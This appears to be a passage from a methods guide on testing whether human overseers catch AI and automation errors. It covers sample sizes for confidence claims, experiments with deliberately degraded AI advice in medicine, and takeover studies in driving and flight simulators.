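Suppose nurses catch all ten wrong scores in a test. This sounds impressive, but nurses who miss one error in five would do the same about 11% of the time. To calculate how many trials are enough, start with the miss rate that the hospital wants to rule out, p. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of catching every error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital needs enough trials to make this chance 5% or less:

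(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 10%, the formula gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 trials. If nurses catch all 29 errors, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the nurses' miss rate is below 10%. The 95% means that nurses with a miss rate of 10% or more would catch all 29 errors at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest trials, but good overseers will often fail it. The table also gives the number needed if the hospital allows one or two misses.

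| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If the hospital wants to show that the miss rate is below 5% and the true rate is 2%, its nurses have only about a 30% chance of catching all 59 errors in the shortest test. In the 124-trial test, they have about a 55% chance of missing no more than two. The hospital must decide before the test whether to allow two misses or none, because allowing an extra miss after seeing the result would make the 95% figure false.

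The same table works for false alarms, with correct outputs in place of errors. To support a claim that the false alarm rate is below 5%, nurses would have to review 59 correct scores without flagging any. Each rung of the ladder also needs its own trials.

### Repeated trials on the same people

These numbers hold only if trials are independent, but an organisation will usually test each overseer several times. If one nurse has misunderstood what the score means, she may miss the same kind of error repeatedly. Her 20 trials then reveal less about nurses in general than single trials with 20 different nurses would.

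Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results from the same person are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person always gets the same result. If each person completes m trials and the correlation is r:

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Ten overseers who face 20 errors each complete 200 trials. If the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 200 trials are equivalent to about 69 independent trials. With no misses, 200 independent trials would support a miss rate below about 1.5%, but 69 would support only a rate below about 4.2%.

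Testing more people helps more than giving the same people more trials. If the correlation between results from the same overseer is 0.1, 200 trials from 40 overseers, each shown five errors, are equivalent to about 143 independent trials. Ten overseers can never provide the equivalent of more than 100, however many trials they complete. That is too few to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, which takes 299 independent trials.

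The tester has to estimate the correlation from a pilot or from similar studies. If nobody misses anything in the main test, the tester can't calculate the correlation from its results, because they show no differences between people.

Cases can create the same problem as people. In each stage of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, 48 participants judged the same ten recordings. This produced 480 judgements per stage, but one unusually difficult recording could have affected 48 of them. A tester should therefore vary the cases as well as the people. Multilevel models can account for repeated judgements, and Samara's *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* explains how to combine these models with signal detection theory.

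### Fixing the threshold and interpreting a pass

An organisation should base its pass threshold on the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose the ambulance service's software ranks 40 life-threatening calls a year as non-urgent. If dispatchers correct 85% of them in time, six patients a year will wait too long. Before it sees any results, the service has to decide whether that is acceptable. Even at a 95% correction rate, dispatchers would have only about a 13% chance of catching all 40. Zhu and Cai use the same calculation for AI agents that must succeed several times in a row, and warn that it holds only if errors are independent.

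The service's claim also limits false alarms to 5%. Using a formula from Gan and Gan, the service can convert the two limits into a minimum sensitivity:

required d' = z(85%) − z(5%) = 1.04 + 1.64 = 2.68

If a pilot finds a d' of only 1.64, dispatchers would have to wrongly flag about 27% of correct rankings to catch 85% of errors. Telling them to be more suspicious would therefore not be enough, and the service would need to improve their training, information or workload before it ran the full test.

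To pass, dispatchers must do better than 85% in the test, because a result of exactly 85% could easily come from a true rate of 80%. With 100 independent trials, the possible results fall into three ranges:

| Errors corrected in time, out of 100 | Conclusion about the 85% claim |
|---|---|
| 92 or more | The result supports the claim at 95% confidence |
| 79 to 91 | The result is inconclusive |
| 78 or fewer | The result refutes the claim at 95% confidence |

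The service should decide in advance that an inconclusive result is not a pass. It also has to account for the correlation between repeated trials on the same person. If 25 dispatchers each face six errors and that correlation is 0.1, the 150 trials provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. As an approximation, the service could keep the same percentages and require dispatchers to correct at least 138 of the 150 errors.

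The service should write down the threshold, the number of trials, the scoring rules and the permitted reasons for excluding a trial, then give the plan to someone outside the project. Schlicker and colleagues registered their study publicly in advance and calculated that they needed 48 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size. That calculation suits a comparison between groups, but a pass-or-fail test needs enough trials to rule out an unacceptable miss rate.

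The plan should also limit retests. Overseers with a true miss rate of 10% have about a 5% chance of catching all 29 errors in the short test. If the organisation ran the test five times and reported only the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to about 21%. After a failure, the organisation should change something, such as the display or the staffing, before retesting, and should report both results.

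If the dispatchers pass, the service has good evidence that people like them correct at least 85% of errors like those in the test, under the conditions it staged. A pass doesn't establish that every dispatcher reaches 85%, because six trials per person are too few to judge individuals. A dispatcher who corrects all six errors could still have a true rate as low as 61%. And if the dispatchers knew they were being tested, they may have watched the screen more closely than on an ordinary night.

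## Running experiments in which the AI is made worse on purpose

Operating records rarely show how many errors overseers miss. Researchers can measure this by altering an AI's outputs before showing them to people. They then know which outputs are wrong and can include as many errors as they need, without putting patients at risk. In recent experiments like this, most of them in medicine, people did much worse when the AI was wrong. Whether researchers can tell how much of that drop the misleading advice caused depends on the design, especially on whether anyone did the same task without AI.

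### A heart-sound AI that gets steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues' experiment had 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened through headphones to 40 heartbeat recordings, which they could replay as often as they liked, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex, two pictures of the sound, and an AI's recommendation. Before starting, participants read that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in validation, a figure the researchers took from published results for a similar system.

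In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that the AI became less reliable with each block of ten recordings:

| Block | Correct recommendations | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |

Each block contained five normal and five abnormal recordings, and the researchers ran a pilot study to make the blocks about equally difficult.

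Joint accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last, but most participants did not report noticing that the AI was getting worse. After the experiment, only six of the 48 (12.5%) said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

Even 37.5% may overstate how many people noticed the decline, because asking them directly suggests there was something to notice. The experiment had no group whose AI stayed at 90%, so we don't know how many people would have reported a decline that never happened. If a quarter of such a group had also said yes, we could learn very little from the answers.

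### Why the decline was hard to see

Participants got no feedback on whether a recommendation was right, so their main clue to the AI's accuracy was how often they disagreed with it. Suppose a physician classifies 80% of recordings correctly on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI were right 96% of the time, she would disagree with it about twice in ten recordings, usually because of her own mistakes. In the second block, where the AI is right 60% of the time, she would disagree about four times. But even with the 96% AI, she would disagree four or more times in about one block out of six, so a careful physician could miss the decline at that stage.

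In the last block she would disagree with about eight recommendations out of ten. Even someone guessing at random would agree with about half, so this should make her suspicious. But she can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong. The participants seem to have blamed themselves, since their confidence in their unassisted answers fell although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians may have doubted their own judgement instead of the AI because they were told it was 96% accurate.

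Participants who had read that the AI was right 75% of the time might have reacted differently to the same disagreements, so the stated accuracy was part of what the experiment tested. Testers can measure this effect by giving different groups different figures. To predict what will happen in service, they should use the figure in the provider's instructions, because the real overseers will have read it.

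### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Half the participants had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. Requiring people to answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a recommendation. The researchers expected the first group to treat the AI's answer as a second opinion and to reject it more often when it was wrong.

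This did not happen. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52.08% right, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had 24 people, who each judged ten recordings in that block.

Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so anyone who changed an answer to match the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants had recorded an independent opinion but often abandoned it.

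The result is too imprecise to show that cognitive forcing does harm. Accuracy varied widely between individuals, and a rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval for the last block from a 2-point advantage for judging first to a 27-point disadvantage. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the method might still help people trained in oversight or able to see more of the patient's record.

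An organisation could have other reasons to make people judge a case before they see the AI's output. Schlicker and colleagues point out that this may help preserve diagnostic skills, although it takes longer. It also gives a tester an unassisted baseline from the same people and cases. This baseline may be slightly too low, because people who know they can revise an answer may take less care over it.

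### An AI that is always wrong

The last block produced the most striking results but is also the hardest to interpret. An AI that gives only wrong answers to yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is always right, because anyone who realises it is always wrong can reverse every answer and score 100%.

The AI in block 3 was the least informative. It called six hearts abnormal and four normal, and was right about half of each group, so it was no more useful than a coin toss. It was best to ignore the AI in block 3 and to do the opposite of what it recommended in block 4.

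It would be unreasonable to expect physicians to work this out within ten recordings without learning any of the right answers. Real malfunctions also rarely reverse every answer, though swapped labels in the software could. Most leave some recommendations correct, so people who follow the AI lose less accuracy. The middle blocks are therefore a better guide to ordinary failures than the last block, and joint accuracy was below the unassisted baseline in those blocks too.

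In Block 4, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as another sign that something was badly wrong. The unassisted accuracy of participants who judged first did not fall significantly with these pictures, so the mismatch probably didn't make the sounds much harder to classify. But it may have confused participants enough to make them rely more on the AI. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They could have done so by showing matching pictures to half the participants in the last block.

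Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, from the most reliable AI to the least. This resembles a system that deteriorates in service, but people used the worst AI after 30 recordings, when they may have been tired or bored. Their steady unassisted accuracy suggests that fatigue was not the main cause of the errors, although it could explain some of the loss of confidence. A better control would be a group that judged the same 40 recordings with an AI that stayed 90% accurate. Reversing the order for half the participants would not have solved the problem, because people who started with an AI that was always wrong would have had little chance to build trust in it.

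Testers can also vary how much trust people build up before the first error. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. To measure how much the first ten suggestions contributed to this drop, a tester would need a second group that saw errors from the start.

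### Joint Activity Testing

Schlicker and colleagues changed the AI's reliability over time. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University instead compare how people perform on cases that the AI handles well, moderately and badly. They call their method *Joint Activity Testing* and have used it since 2020. A tester picks cases that cover this range, has people assess them with and without the AI, and reports their results separately for each level of AI performance rather than as one average.

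The three researchers describe their largest such test in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten past intensive care cases each, using an early-warning tool much like the hypothetical one on the hospital ward. All participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. There were four display conditions:

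- no help from the AI
- the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations by the AI that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient, up to 10. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120% worse. These percentages compare the change in participants' concern with the gap between their unaided ratings of emergencies and other cases. Suppose that, without AI, they rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 3 for other cases, a gap of four points. A 100% loss then lowers an emergency's rating from 7 to 3, the same as a routine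 case. A 120% loss lowers it to 2.2, so the nurse is less worried about the emergency than about a typical stable patient.

Participants working without AI easily assessed some of the patients that the algorithm struggled with, so these patients were not simply hard to assess. A misleading prediction led participants to misjudge even these cases, where a nurse would seem well placed to correct the AI. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants were still trying and had not knowingly left the decision to the AI, but they couldn't reliably tell which predictions were wrong.

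The annotations made no significant difference when people could also see the prediction, although designers often add such explanations to help people catch errors. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overrode the annotations even when the highlighted data did not support it. Like predictions, annotations shown alone helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, but the effect was weaker.

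An average would hide these losses. If every prediction were either very accurate (a 60% gain) or very misleading (a 108% loss), the average effect would still be positive as long as fewer than about 36% were misleading.

The experiment is large, but most of the participants were undergraduates. In their AI Frontiers article, Morey, Rayo and Woods write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. That may be right, but the experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to establish it. Each participant saw ten cases, so the results for the most misleading predictions probably depend on only a few patients. Participants also rated their concern without having to act on it, so the experiment measured the quality of their judgement, not whether a doctor would have arrived in time.

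Joint Activity Testing takes more time, money and expertise than running an algorithm on stored data. Most of the group's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers warn against fixing each failure a test reveals and then declaring the system safe, because every test misses some failures and a fix can create new ones. They would rather use the results to help people recognise and recover from failures the designers did not expect.

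### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

An overseer can check more in a chatbot's advice than in a yes-or-no recommendation, because the chatbot presents an argument. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out in *Trust or Verify* to measure how far physicians accept wrong diagnostic advice from a chatbot, and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

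The trial gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The other half received the recommendations without these errors. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

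Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also chose the best diagnosis less often, scoring 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

These averages probably understate the effect of an error on someone who reads it. They cover all six cases, but only three contained inserted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. The scoring also reduced the measured effect, because physicians who chose the wrong diagnosis could still earn a fair score. According to the trial's registration, they earned points for plausible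 alternative diagnoses, evidence on both sides and sensible next steps.

However, some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from automation bias, and the trial can't separate the two because it had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Suppose a physician would score 70% on her own and 90% with good advice. If she recognises bad advice and ignores it, she scores 70%, which is 20 points lower than with good advice even though she showed no automation bias. If she scores 50% instead, the gap is 40 points, of which 20 come from being misled and 20 from not having good advice.

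The trial therefore shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better with no advice. Dratsch and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong suggestions has the same limitation. Schlicker and colleagues and Morey, Rayo and Woods could separate the harm done by flawed advice from the loss of good advice because they measured what people did without AI.

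All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not fully protect them from being misled by the errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested behavioural nudges as a way to reduce this problem. A nudge changes how people see their options to influence their choices without restricting them. In the trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all the physicians received flawed advice, with deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw two cues.

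One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it could be wrong. The other was a coloured light for each case. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

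Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. So the cues probably helped, but the benefit could be very small. Because the two cues always appeared together, the trial can't show whether the physicians needed both. Testing this would take two more groups, each shown only one of the cues.

The light also changes what the experiment measures. A wrong recommendation with a red light is closer to an announced failure than a silent one, so physicians may score well because they responded to the warning rather than because they found the error themselves. Wrong recommendations with a green light would be the most informative cases. If physicians check these less carefully than recommendations with no light, the light makes some errors more dangerous.

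Inserted errors may also be easier for the three models to spot than real ones. The researchers added these mistakes to GPT-5.1's advice. If GPT-5.1 had made them itself, it might have been confident about them, and the other two models might have shared the misconception. The trial could therefore overstate how well the light would work in practice. To check, the researchers could repeat it with mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

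The 7.6-point gain and the 14.0-point loss in the earlier trial are not directly comparable, because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different control groups. The control group in the earlier trial had advice without inserted errors, whereas both groups in the nudge trial had flawed advice. The results therefore don't show that the nudge undoes about half the damage.

### Recommendations that discriminate

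An AI can also treat one group of people worse than another while each of its recommendations looks reasonable. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied this with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

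Without the fair AI for comparison, a high rate of agreement with the discriminatory one could have meant either that the professionals accepted unfair advice or that most of the advice happened to be good. The professionals agreed with both systems at the same rate, which suggests that they were not responding to the difference between them. This doesn't show that they wanted to discriminate, since a bias that is obvious across 1,000 applications can be invisible in one. A further experiment could give some overseers a running count of the AI's recommendations for men and women to see whether they then intervene.

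### Designing an experiment for the ward

Suppose the hospital wants to know what happens when blood results stop arriving and its early-warning tool's scores become too low. It could replay 40 past patients in a training room and divide its nurses at random into four groups.

| Group | What the nurses work with | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Patient data only | Shows whether a faulty tool is worse than none |
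| Stable tool | Accurate scores throughout | Shows the effect of fatigue, and how many nurses report a decline that did not happen |
| Failing tool | Accurate scores at first, then some that are too low | Measures how nurses cope with a silent failure |
| Failing tool with a warning | The same scores, plus a banner about missing blood results | Measures how much the warning helps |

The group without the tool needs the same missing blood results as the nurses with the failing tool.

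*Order.* The failure should come after enough accurate scores for nurses to have grown used to the tool, but not always at the same patient. If it always began with patient 21, patients 21 to 40 might be harder than the first 20. The hospital can vary the order so that half the nurses see a given patient with an accurate score and half with a wrong one. It could also let the tool recover for a few patients and then fail again. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this, because the tool's performance in their study declined steadily.

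All nurses who use the tool should receive the provider's normal instructions, including its accuracy figures, but should not be told that the hospital is testing whether nurses catch errors.

To make the failure realistic, the hospital should remove the blood results from the data the tool receives and let the tool calculate its own scores. Editing the scores by hand is easier and gives the tester more control, but the edited scores may not resemble any failure the tool can produce. Every display that uses the missing results should also change.

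Frequent errors may alert people who would miss a rare one. In both physician trials, half the recommendations shown to participants who received flawed advice contained errors, and in the last block of the heart-sound experiment all of them were wrong. Rarer errors require more participants. If only one score in 20 is wrong, each nurse sees two errors among 40 patients, so the hospital would need 15 nurses in a group to collect 30 errors.

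A quiet training room lacks the interruptions and time pressure of a ward, which probably makes the task easier, so the results could be too optimistic. They could also be too pessimistic, because the room has no patients, and a nurse on the ward might notice that someone looks pale regardless of the score. The participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. The hospital could reduce both problems by adding phone calls and other tasks, and by letting nurses ask how a patient looks and receive a scripted answer.

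In the debriefing, the hospital should find out what nurses noticed before it tells them about the fault. It could start with an open question, such as "How did the shift go?", and then ask whether the tool had changed. Nurses with the stable tool should answer the same questions. The people who sort the answers should not know which group each nurse was in, because sorting takes judgement. In the heart-sound experiment, the two researchers who categorised the open answers agreed only moderately at first and had to discuss their differences.

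Schlicker and colleagues debriefed all their participants, which matters when an experiment has given people false information. A nurse may leave believing the tool is more accurate than it is, or that her judgement is poor because it often disagreed with the scores. The hospital should show her which scores were wrong and how her assessments compared with the right answers. It should also ask her not to discuss the fault with colleagues until everyone has taken part, since a nurse who expects missing blood results will look for them.

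## Testing takeover of control in simulators

The doctors and nurses in the previous experiments had time to study each case, but a driver or pilot whose automation fails may have only seconds to respond. A takeover is the transfer of active control from the system to a person during operation. Testers usually stage takeovers in a simulator or on a closed track, because a failed takeover on a real road or in a real flight could kill someone.

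### From reliable automation to sudden failure

A takeover test begins with a long period in which the automation works well, so that participants come to rely on it. The automation then fails unexpectedly, and the researchers record how participants respond.

The simulated failure should resemble one that the real system could have. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* simulated a car that drifts into the oncoming lane on a bend, using paths and warnings recorded on a real country road with Volkswagen's and Tesla's driver assistance. Boeing's test for the 737 MAX, by contrast, reproduced the aircraft's movement without the alerts that accompanied it.

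One reaction time is not enough to describe a takeover, so testers record several things.

| What to measure | Example in a car | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The driver looks at the obstacle or shows surprise | She may expect the car to avoid it |
| Getting ready | She puts her hands on the wheel | Hands can rest there without steering |
| First action | She starts to steer or brake | A fast reaction can be the wrong one |
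| Quality of control | How hard she swerves, and how close she comes to other cars | A smooth manoeuvre may start too late |
| Outcome | She hits the obstacle or avoids it | A lucky escape counts the same as a good response |

Researchers don't agree on when the driver's first action begins. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, note that in some studies any input counted, while in others the driver had to turn the wheel by two degrees or press the brake pedal 10% of the way. The tester should choose a threshold in advance and use it for every design. Otherwise, one design could look safer than another only because the first action was defined differently.

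The test also needs a baseline in which people face the same event while driving manually. A crash is not evidence against the automation if the obstacle appeared too late for anyone to avoid. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers reacted to hazards later, and had less time left before a collision, when they supervised automation that steered and controlled speed than when they drove manually. Most manual drivers had begun to respond before the hazard fully developed.

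### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested drivers on a track in Sweden, so the participants felt the motion of a real car. In two of the three experiments, 76 people supervised a car that they believed was driving itself, while a safety driver controlled it from the back seat. This Wizard-of-Oz method lets researchers test automation that doesn't exist yet.

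Before the drive, the researchers told participants to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, giving objects in the lane as an example of something it might not handle. The car then followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, and participants who looked away too long or too often received reminders.

The obstacle was a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Participants could first see it from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The vehicle in front then hid the obstacle until it was about three seconds away, when that vehicle suddenly changed lanes. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. This was a known limit of the system rather than a malfunction, but it had the same effect on the driver as a silent failure.

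Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 39%.

Inattention doesn't explain these crashes. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) found from the videos that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Yet a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never began to steer. Everyone who avoided the obstacle was steering at least a second before reaching it.

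In terms of the five links, these drivers detected the obstacle but did not decide to intervene. Almost all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Based on eye tracking, they would have seemed attentive, so written instructions and a record of where they looked would not have been enough to show that they would step in.

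Pipkorn and colleagues also tested a rule that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 drivers under this rule crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%). They conclude that holding the wheel isn't sufficient to prevent a crash, which the nine crashes establish. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points fewer crashes with the rule to 25 points more. The rule might also help with other failures, such as when the car steers the wrong way and the driver can feel it through the wheel.

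All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the obstacle, but so did 25 drivers who avoided it. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. Participants gave their ratings after the event, so such ratings may not identify risky overseers in advance. Someone who has just hit an obstacle may report high trust because it explains why she didn't steer.

### One surprise per person

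After the first failure, a participant knows that the automation can fail and that the researchers are willing to make it fail. She will probably watch more closely from then on, so each person provides only one truly surprising trial.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeovers from automated driving, with 4,556 participants. Within studies that compared a first takeover with a second, people took over about one second faster the second time, which is a large change given that the average across all the studies was 2.72 seconds. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, so many published averages mix surprised drivers with prepared ones.

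Suppose drivers must take over within 3.5 seconds to avoid a crash. They take 4 seconds on average for the first failure and 3 seconds for each of the next four. Their overall average of 3.2 seconds is under the deadline, but a driver whose automation fails once in several years will face something like the first failure each time.

Drivers respond faster the second time partly because they expect a failure and partly because they have practised finding the pedals and switching off the automation. In a handful of studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, people who could anticipate the request to take over responded about half a second faster. Expectation may therefore account for a good part of the one-second gain, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies involved different situations.

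If only first trials count, claiming a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence requires successful trials from 59 different drivers. Giving 15 drivers 20 simulated automation failures each would produce 300 trials, but only 15 would be first trials. If an ambulance service surprised each of its 25 dispatchers once and all of them succeeded, it could claim with the same confidence only that dispatchers like them would fail less than about 11% of the time.

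Comparing two designs takes even more people. Suppose 28% of drivers crash with the present design and a manufacturer hopes a new display will halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the manufacturer would need about 130 drivers in each group. That is about 260 in all, more than three times as many as Victor and colleagues tested in the two experiments together.

Testers can still use the same people for comparisons that don't depend on a first automation failure. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study of 40 drivers, everyone completed a low-risk and a high-risk drive, but in the final drive the automation failed early for some drivers and late for others. The same driver could not have experienced both as a first failure.

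Later trials can also be used to measure how well an alert driver controls the car, but the tester should report them separately and not use them to support claims about surprise. A few uneventful sessions might make people less suspicious, and so might hazards that never materialise, like those in the hazard perception study. Neither is likely to make people as unsuspecting as they were in the first trial.

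### Silent failures and takeover requests

Some cars are designed to alert the driver to take control, so that the automation does not fail silently. Engineers call this alert a takeover request. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports what happened when drivers received a request before the same kind of event in which 21 of 76 drivers had crashed.

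Participants again travelled for 30 minutes on the test track before the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed an obstacle. Some had automation that took full responsibility for the driving, so they could do other things. The automation prompted them to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. A comparison group used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver. Nobody crashed in any group.

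The comparison group's success shows that the obstacle was avoidable. In the other two groups, drivers who received the early request tended to brake earlier, sometimes before the obstacle was in view. Even the late request came about six seconds before the vehicle in front moved, and drivers were driving manually by the time they had to swerve.

This is good evidence that people can respond to a timely request, but not that they would notice a failure without one. The researchers also assumed that the system could issue a request even for an obstacle its radar couldn't yet detect. On the road, a car can't issue a request for an obstacle it doesn't recognise, and the dangerous cases may be the ones in which no request arrives.

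In Zhang and colleagues' review, a request made people take over only 0.58 seconds faster on average. That seems small compared with a fall in crashes from 28% to zero, partly because average takeover times leave out people who never took over. If an alert raised the number of drivers who responded from 80 to 100 out of 100, and every driver who responded took three seconds, it would prevent 20 crashes without changing the average.

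In a few studies, people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual takeover request, which someone looking at a phone can miss. Holding a device slowed responses by about 1.3 seconds. People took about 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time, perhaps because they checked the mirrors or adjusted their position first. A slow takeover with plenty of time may be safer than a fast one just before a collision.

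Drivers can also take control quickly while paying too little attention to the road. Pipkorn gave 30 drivers four takeover requests each on public roads, in non-emergency conditions. All of them switched off the automation within ten seconds. But they usually looked first at the instrument panel, where the request appeared, and about 5% switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead. Drivers took up to 15 seconds after the request to pay as much attention to the road as they did in manual driving, so a test that ended when they took control would have missed this delay.

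### Pilots and rehearsed emergencies

Professional training reduces some of these problems, but it can also make a test too easy. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators and often know which one is coming, so they get much more practice at carrying out a response than at working out which response is needed.

In a 2013 experiment, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how 18 airline pilots handled emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that they used a high-fidelity Boeing 747 simulator. The emergencies came from the pilots' regular training and included a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Each pilot faced them both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form, as they might arise in flight.

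Pilots responded appropriately and similarly to one another when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Lack of skill at flying the manoeuvre can't fully explain the difference, because the same pilots performed well when the emergencies came in the familiar form.

The real gap may be larger, because a pilot in a simulator knows that something is likely to go wrong. With only 18 pilots, the experiment doesn't give a precise failure rate for airline crews in general, but it does give a strong reason not to accept training records as proof that crews can cope. A pilot may have ten successful stall recoveries on her record without ever having had to recognise a stall for herself.

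TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, raised a related concern in a report for the FAA on stall training. Pilots could begin a stall exercise in the simulator at their own pace, but they cannot choose when a stall begins in operation. TNO suggested that too large a difference between the two could be hazardous.

Airlines can help pilots cope with new surprises by varying the time, cause and circumstances of failures in training. The final test should still use circumstances that the pilots haven't practised.

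### When better automation makes recovery worse

People often handle the first failure of reliable automation worse than later ones. Psychologists call this the first-failure effect. The effect raises the question of whether improving the automation makes the eventual failure harder to handle.

Automation can improve by failing less often or by doing more of the work. Bailey and Scerbo studied the first in 2007. They found that people trusted a more reliable system more, and that those who trusted it more were worse at monitoring it, which fits the idea of complacency.

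Onnasch and colleagues examined the second kind in a 2014 meta-analysis. More automated systems tended to improve performance and reduce workload while they functioned, but people did worse when those systems failed. The losses were most likely when automation chose or carried out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. This is consistent with Bainbridge's account of people who fall out of the loop.

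Pipkorn's results don't fit this pattern easily. The drivers who crashed had automation that required constant supervision. Those with more advanced automation, which let them stop watching the road, avoided the same kind of obstacle. Pipkorn could not confirm the assumption that more automation typically leads to poorer performance, but she adds that this assumption doesn't apply when systems also differ in how well they alert people.

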